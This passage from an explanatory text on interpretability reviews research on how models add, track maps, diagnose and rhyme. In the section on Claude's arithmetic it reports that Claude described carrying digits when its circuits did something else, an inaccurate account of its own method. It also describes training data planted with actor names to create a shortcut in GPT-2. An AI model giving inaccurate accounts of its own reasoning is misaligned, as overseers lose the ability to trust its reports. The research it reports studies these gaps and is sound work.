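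Multiplication looked much messier at first. Networks learned it, but their internal states seemed to contain waves at every speed, which suggested a method that people could hardly interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent mess to the analysis, which had sorted the numbers in the order that suits addition. The network instead orders them as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, we can multiply them by adding 3 and 4 to get the seventh power, which is the same as the first, 3. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Once the researchers had put the numbers in this order, they found a few clean waves and the same trick with angles as in addition.

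### Tracing a sum through Claude

A language model is far larger than these networks and does much besides arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore traced single prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They were looking for circuits, meaning sets of parts that together carry out one procedure. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which on the way to an answer. Making one takes several steps:

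1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to do the same work with 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a meaning that people can recognise.
2. Run the prompt through the substitute. The parts that move information from one word to another still behave as they did in the original, and a correction term covers any remaining difference between the two.
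3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and drop the weak connections.
4. Group features with related meanings and label the groups by hand.
5. Return to the original model and turn a group of features down, or replace it with another. If the graph is right, the answer should change as it predicts.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph showed two main pathways working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for things like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". The other dealt only with last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

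The features for pairs of digits work like the addition table that children memorise. The network needs them as an intermediate step because a feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect directly that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted sums for those two pairs have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four inputs go into both totals. If the first two are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

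Anthropic's researchers then changed features in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. These results support separate pathways for size and last digit, but the last digit didn't always change as expected.

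The digit features were also active in texts with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found the one for 6 and 9 active at the end of an academic citation, where the model was about to give the year. The journal, *Polymer*, published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end.

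### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even those graphs cover a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

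Strictly speaking, a graph describes the substitute rather than the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a substitute can match the model's behaviour without working in the same way. They regard intervention as the best available check, because the researchers read its effect from the original model's answer. The check is not fully independent, though, because the features that the researchers change still come from the substitute.

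Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions also guarantee some of the predicted effects. They fix the features in the earlier layers at chosen values, so those features have to behave as the graph predicts. Changes in the model's final answer are therefore better evidence. In the swap from 1995 to 1998, for example, the graph predicted the new digit and the original model produced it.

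### What Claude said about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers made a graph for the prompt that included this question and found the same features as before, which made a rough estimate and worked out the last digit instead of carrying.

Their explanation is that the model acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. But it had to learn to produce the answer directly, with no written steps to copy, so it developed a method that no text describes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class Claude's account as incomplete rather than false, because it leaves out the lookup features. That seems generous, since carrying is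 a specific step that the graph did not show. The same gap between explanation and method can appear whenever a model explains itself in writing, but here it does not affect the answer, and the method Claude described is a correct way to add.

### Many rules or a few circles?

Studies of other language models have described the models' arithmetic in two ways that sound incompatible. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argued that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules with no single algorithm behind them. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range and another when it leaves a certain remainder, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most rules. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found instead that models represent numbers on a helix, like the thread of a screw.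 The position along the helix gives the size of a number, and the position around it gives the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. They argued that models add with the Clock method on this helix.

The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 applies a rule, and it also picks out one position on a circle with ten places. Claude's two pathways, one estimating the sum's rough size and the other computing an exact remainder, fit both descriptions. But Claude also has features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which circles and waves do not describe well.

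In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, down to individual neurons. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. It does not turn six places round a circle of twelve, as the small networks do, even though earlier work had shown that models store the months in a circle. It represents the sum on circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. Among numbers below 100, 14 shares its place on the circle of 20 with 34, 54, 74 and 94, and its place on the circle of 50 with 64, so only 14 fits both.

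To test this, the researchers copied part of the internal state from one prompt into another. With the state from "6+8=", the model answered a question about months with "February". In the other direction, with the state from "six months after August", it answered a plain addition prompt with 14. Across all the months questions, this second transfer gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were off by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. It never produced the name of a month.

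The model adds mainly with 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there, and it uses the same group for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 deal with odd and even numbers, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

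Llama's wrong answers show that it can add correctly and still fail at the separate step of converting the sum into a month. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it answers incorrectly, but the correct sum of 30 is often present inside the model. On questions like this that Llama got wrong, Feucht and colleagues could recover the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. They did not work out how Llama converts the sum into a month. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may do this differently.

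### Sums in disguise

If a model has a general way of adding, it should work even when the numbers look unfamiliar. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, tested this by replacing the digits and signs with new symbols. Each prompt defined the symbols, then gave a sum written in them. In the hardest version, the symbols were words that formed a question. "What is the capital of France, answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071, with the last word as the equals sign. The correct answer was 40896.

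The table gives the share of correct answers, out of 50 for each model in each condition:

| Symbols in the sum | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that ask for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that ask a short question | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

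New symbols alone lowered accuracy only a little, and most of the drop came from the meanings of the words. Even then, GPT-4o always attempted the sum and never answered the question about France, though it got the sum wrong more often. Only o1 and r1, which reason at length before they answer, sometimes answered the question in the words instead.

De Leeuw and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities. Two of their four models were almost unaffected, so the weakness is not a property of language models in general. The test requires both translating the symbols and adding the numbers, and the scores do not show which skill failed. The researchers did not give the task to people, who might also make mistakes when a sum reads like a question. The test used only five different sums. GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in four of the five conditions,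 which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not show how well current models would do.

The narrower result is still useful because it shows that a circuit can add correctly but start with the wrong numbers. A test with ordinary digits will not reveal this failure.

### Does a correct but unhuman method count as understanding?

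Parts of these methods resemble how people add. People also know single-digit sums by heart, and some estimate the size of an answer before they work out the last digit. But hardly anyone would add using five rotating angles, or convert August to a point on a circle of fifty.

None of this makes the answers less correct. Memorising the table wasn't cheating either, since it broke no rule. It is more useful to ask whether the method is general. The small network first memorised its training pairs, then learned to add any two of its 113 numbers, and it deserves credit for that change.

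*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) proposes a standard for understanding that does not depend on human methods. On this account, a model understands something to the extent that it has sound circuitry for it, it uses that circuitry reliably in the right cases, and that circuitry determines its answer. Circuitry is sound if its internal states match the structure of the subject closely enough to give right answers across a stated range of cases. The angle method is sound for numbers modulo 113 because going round a circle has the same structure as addition with wrap-around.

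This standard separates failures that a single score would lump together. When Llama computes 30 and then names the wrong month, its circuitry for the sum is sound, but the sum does not determine its answer. People who can do something can usually explain it, so a poor explanation counts against their understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is unsafe for models, which may use different mechanisms to do a task and to explain it. Claude's inaccurate claim that it carries digits is therefore weak evidence that it cannot add. Using a circuit of many partial rules does not count against Claude either, provided that the rules together cover the range of cases.

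A pocket calculator is a harder case for their standard. Its circuitry is sound and always controls the answer, yet few people would say that it understands addition. One difference is that somebody else has to decide when to add and which numbers to enter. The small network is in the same position, since every input it receives is a sum. It also has no information connecting its symbols to counting. Claude, by contrast, used its addition features to work out a journal's year of publication from a volume number, without being told to add. That is better evidence of understanding than getting 36 + 59 right, though Lindsey and colleagues have not yet worked out how the model recognises that a citation calls for a sum.

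## A route planner, a diagnosis and a rhyme: judging whether a model understood

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands a task when sound circuitry determines its answer. Checking that means looking inside the network, but most people who have to judge a model see only its answers. It isn't safe to infer understanding from a run of correct answers, or a lack of it from a strange mistake, as they do. For example, two groups of researchers studied the same model, which gives taxi directions in Manhattan, and disagreed about whether it had a map.

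### Taxi directions and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a network trained only on lists of directions would learn a map of the streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north, north-east, east. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random walks through the city.

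All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time. On new pairs of start and destination, the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal turns are weak evidence of a map, and use a simplified version of the game Connect 4 to show why. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. Every column is a legal choice until it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. They therefore added three harder tests:

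- Compression: two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, leave the taxi in the same situation. The model fails if it allows some continuation after one route but gives a turn in that continuation less than a 1% chance after the other.
- Distinction: two different situations allow different continuations. The score is the share of these differences that the model's predictions reflect.
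- Detours: at each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replace the model's choice with another legal turn. They then count the routes that are still valid.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
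| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

These detours were random legal turns. When the researchers instead forced the random-walk model to take its least probable legal turn at 75% of turns, the share of its routes that were valid fell to 51%.

They also wrote a program that drew a street map to fit the random-walk model's routes, using real streets wherever it could. Some streets on the map ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and others would have needed a flyover to cross the neighbourhood. The researchers then took correct routes and changed turns at random, as often as the model made mistakes. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

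### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal state over many rides at the moment the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all rides, which gave one feature per intersection. Using these features, they could read the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

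A readable position could still be one that the model does not use, so they tried to move the taxi by editing the internal state:

1. Choose two intersections that are each one turn from the same destination, but need different turns to reach it.
2. Give the model a route that ends at one of them.
3. Subtract that intersection's feature from the internal state and add the other's.
4. See which turn the model chooses.

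In 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

The evidence for the streets between the intersections is a little weaker. The researchers inserted an intersection's feature, gave the model a turn, and checked which feature grew most. The correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. They also found a representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. The taxi went north when they fixed the compass to north. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

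Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to how the network tracks the taxi's position. It stores the features for thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal state, so they overlap. Normally the signal for the true intersection is the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. Training routes typically began nine turns from the destination, while the routes that produced the impossible streets typically began 32 turns away. When the signal weakens, the feature for another intersection can become more active than the true one, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there.

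Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so the wrong intersection often allows the same turn as the right one. The model also uses its estimates of the taxi's earlier positions, which helps it recover.

The forced detours caused trouble in the same way. A single forced turn disturbed the model's internal state no more than a turn the model chose, but repeated forcing kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time. The compression test also measured something other than what was intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and found that the model's internal state placed both routes in every pair at the correct intersection. The errors came later, on the difficult continuations.

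As a final check, the researchers added the feature for the correct intersection to the model's internal state after every turn. The share of long routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the change repaired about two thirds of the faulty routes. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of those failures remained. Even before the change, the model failed on more detour rides than contained an illegal turn, so losing track of its position cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also supplied the position, which a route planner has to work out for itself.

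Vafa and colleagues were wrong about what the random-walk model stored, although their tests correctly predicted that it would be unreliable. They were closer to the truth about the other two models, which were trained on shortest paths. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to those models, they could reliably read the positions of only 13% of intersections, or 17% for the version with traffic. The model that was best at finding short routes therefore had a much worse map than the one trained on random walks.

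### Orbits without a law of gravity

A street map gives researchers something definite to look for inside a network. It is harder to say what a model should contain if it has grasped a law of physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approached this through the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

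force ∝ (mass of the planet × mass of the sun) / distance²

The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. It predicted the positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. A model that relied on Newton's law should need few examples, but its force predictions were poor.

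To find out what law the predictions implied, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. When they replaced the transformer with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

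Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, because the search that produced them returns a formula even when there is no pattern to find. The results are better evidence that the model had no force law than that it had five.

It is also fair to ask whether the model could have learned a law of force. A planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the mass is hard to infer from positions alone. The researchers partly met this objection by giving the model two correct forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each visibly moves the other, and again got a nonsensical formula. Still, the model did succeed at predicting orbits, which Kepler also did without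 a law of force.

In a small side experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. The models' predictions of the force at the remaining moments were mostly poor, although their training text includes a great deal of physics. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned the law of gravity but failed to recognise that it applied.

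### The diagnosis

The taxi model's errors made it look worse than it was. A model that answers correctly, on the other hand, may have reached its answer by a superficial route. Lindsey and colleagues examined this possibility with a medical question. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and its second was protein in the urine.

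Both are good answers, Queloz and Beckmann explain, because the description suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and both are further signs of it. But the prompt never names the disease. The model could have produced "visual disturbances" simply because those words often appear near the words in the prompt in medical text, or it could have inferred the diagnosis first.

An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer, showed the second route. Features for the woman's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other signs. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the rival diagnosis. A doctor who had ruled out preeclampsia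 might give the same answer. This is more convincing than a change to an unrelated answer would have been, since damage to almost any part of a network can spoil its output.

This is close to how a doctor would reason, and "understood" is a reasonable word for it if it means connecting symptoms through a disease. The experiment covers only one prompt and does not show whether the model also represents why preeclampsia affects a patient's sight. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found both a sound route to the answer and a superficial one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin", but Dallas also had a direct connection to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the route through the state was strong enough to determine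 the answer.

### The rhyme

A model can also explain something correctly and then fail to do it. GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it ended the third line with "soft", although the first line ended with "out". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it said they do not.

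In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Goodfellow also had in mind when writing about image classifiers. They argue that an exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but that this is enough for people, who misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right and still misinterprets the concept elsewhere. If models can do that, an exam designed for people does not show what a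 model understands.

The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge whether something is an example of the concept, to produce an example, and to edit an example so that it does or does not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these further tasks that the model gets wrong.

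Guessing gives 50% on the yes-or-no task, so the error rate is doubled to make 1 mean no better than guessing. A rate of 0.55 on that task means about 27% of the answers were wrong. The rates for producing and editing examples are not doubled, so 0.40 means 40% wrong. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model had to produce either an example or a non-example and later say which it was. These scores are also doubled.

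| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

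Claude 3.5 was the best at producing examples but the second worst at judging those examples consistently. A person who is good at one of these is normally good at the other.

In another, automatic test, a model answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote five related questions, answered those, and graded its own answers. The researchers also had it write slightly wrong answers to see if it caught them. On average, models graded about 31% of answers wrongly, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves a bad answer. But the test also counts every grading mistake as a misunderstanding of the concept, even a simple slip, so it could instead overestimate potemkin understanding.

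The larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not test people on the same tasks. They show failures that nobody who understood the concept would make, such as the "out" and "soft" poem. But people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet do not always write a correct one, so without human scores we can't tell how much of a 40% error rate is peculiar to models. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates do not describe current ones.

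Queloz and Beckmann object to the name because it implies there is nothing behind the facade, whereas GPT-4o could state the rule and recognise a breach of it. Separate mechanisms may be at work, as with Claude's account of its own addition, and we cannot tell from GPT-4o's answers alone which one failed. Lindsey and colleagues did find a mechanism for rhyming in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Suppressing those features at that point made the planned word less likely. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

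### The film critic who went by the cast

Text classifiers can mix a shortcut with a sound method, as the aeroplane classifier did with the blank strips. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews they planted the name of an actor, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, each in three versions:

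| Review | "Good" actor's name | Original name | "Bad" actor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% right | 84.1% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 33.4% right | 69.9% right | 87.4% right |

With the original names, the model was right 77% of the time. Misleading names lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. If the researchers had tested only reviews in which the planted name matched the verdict, the model would have scored 92% and looked excellent. When they planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

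Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. These heads responded strongly to the planted names and pushed the answer towards "positive" or "negative" before the model had processed the whole review. Switching them off cut the average loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed the results for the original names.

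Queloz and Beckmann cite this as a case of reliable performance that rests on a shortcut, but that is only half right. The planted names could not have helped with the original reviews, so the 77% came from something else, presumably words that express an opinion. A person might also expect more of a film with a favourite actor, but would not read a complaint about falling asleep as praise because of the cast. "Understood" fits part of what this model does, and we can't tell from the score which part it is using on a given review.

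### Why a model can fail at something it is able to do

A model may make mistakes for reasons other than a missing ability. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish four obstacles that can keep a model from producing a right answer even when its circuitry is sound.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The network has no sound circuitry for the task. | The taxi models that learned shortest paths have a poor map. |
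| Unused | The circuitry exists but stays inactive. | Some of Llama 3's rules for arithmetic respond only to numbers in a certain range. |
| Misapplied | The circuitry is active but works on the wrong case. | The random-walk taxi model uses a good map with the wrong position. |
| Outvoted | The circuitry works, but other mechanisms have more influence on the answer. | A model rejects a valid argument because its premises are absurd. |
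| Short of computing room | The model has to answer before it can complete the necessary steps. | A model must give its answer at once, with no reasoning text. |

A model can contain a mechanism that works correctly and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweigh it. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly judges the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" to be valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. Other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are, and they make the model less likely to accept the argument. People often make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly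 100%.

A model may fail a test because it lacks knowledge other than the ability being tested. Psychologists test whether children can represent other people's beliefs with stories such as one about somebody who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The right answer is that the person expects chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how Tomer Ullman changed the story in 2023 by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test, but it often failed to account for the person now being able to see the popcorn. Ullman doubted that the model had any grasp of other minds. In 2025, however, another group found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag allows a person to see. The model had failed to connect "transparent" with seeing, so it lacked knowledge about bags rather than about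 beliefs.

The remedy depends on the cause. If circuitry is missing, the model needs more or better training data. The taxi models suggest that variety matters more than good examples, since training on wandering routes produced a better map than training on efficient ones. If the circuitry exists but is unused, misapplied or outvoted, Queloz and Beckmann suggest that post-training may be enough. If the model lacks computing room, it may only need to write out more of its reasoning before it answers.

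The remedies also work as tests. If extra reasoning text fixes the error, the model needed more room to work through the problem. If strengthening an internal signal fixes it, the model already had the ability. If nothing helps, the ability may be missing, or the researchers may not have found the right place to intervene. Outsiders can try only the first test on GPT-4o's poem, because OpenAI has not published the model's weights.

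## Chess ideas and proofs found by machines, and whether people can learn them

The taxi models and GPT-4o's poem contained mistakes that a person could spot. But some programs now outplay every expert, so nobody can judge them by whether their choices look right. Another test is whether experts can learn what the program found. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits it with opening up new strategies to people who play and study Go. To measure that kind of learning, researchers need to test experts before and after they study a machine's ideas, as one group has done with chess.

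### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Training repeats four steps:

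1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of possible continuations.
2. It records the position, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the result of the game.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to these records.
4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the updated network takes over the self-play.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the error for one position is:

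error = (result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (share of simulations × log of the network's probability)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10% but 60% of the simulations go to it. Raising the network's probability towards 60% lowers the error. The search looks further ahead than the network's first guess, so its choices are usually a little better. The network learns to make those choices immediately, and the next search starts from a better guess.

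### Looking for human ideas inside the network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network trained this way contains anything like the ideas in chess books. The researchers defined a concept as a rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves.

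They then used probes. A probe is a small model that tries to predict a concept's value from a network's internal state. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them:

predicted value = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + constant

For each concept, the researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A penalty kept most of the probes' weights at zero. The main score, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average value. They trained a separate probe for each layer at many points in AlphaZero's training, to see where and when each concept appeared. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels.

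Probes predicted many concepts poorly until about training step 32,000 of one million, when their scores rose quickly. From step 64,000 on, probes halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without search.

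Concepts became important to AlphaZero's evaluations in an order that would be familiar to a chess teacher. The number and worth of the pieces mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions before he saw these results. He thought the version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 because it had a much better grasp of what the pieces were worth, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

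AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves as it trained, whereas human players widened theirs over the centuries. At the start of training, AlphaZero gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. By the end, its choice was about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the variety was equivalent to little more than one move, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had grown to nearly four. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records mostly cover fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its beginner phase.

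Separate training runs also produced different preferences, so machines, like people, don't all play chess the same way. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two runs gave the second reply at least 85%.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A high score shows that a weighted sum can recover the concept from the internal state, but the network may not use the concept to choose moves. The probe may also have picked up something that tends to occur with the concept. The taxi researchers addressed this problem by editing the internal state, but in chess it is hard to change one concept alone. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives the example of a queen that shields its king from an enemy piece. Moving the queen out of danger would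 leave the king in check, so one change alters two concepts.

A low score may also mean that the network lacks the concept, stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, or has a different version of it. The researchers examined the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's overall evaluation. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. The probe's errors therefore revealed something about AlphaZero that the concept's definition left out.

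The biggest limit is that researchers can probe only for concepts they already have, so the study would have missed any ideas that were new to people. Most scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

### Extracting ideas that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find such ideas without naming them first:

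1. **Choose difficult positions.** They took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. **Compare lines of play.** For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it had rated lower.
3. **Find a direction that separates them.** They looked for a direction v in the network's internal state z such that, at every step, v · z for the preferred line is at least as high as v · z for the weaker lines. (The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.) If AlphaZero was avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the directions that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight.
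4. **Check that it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. **Check that it is new.** They recorded the network's internal states for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the first set than from the second. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

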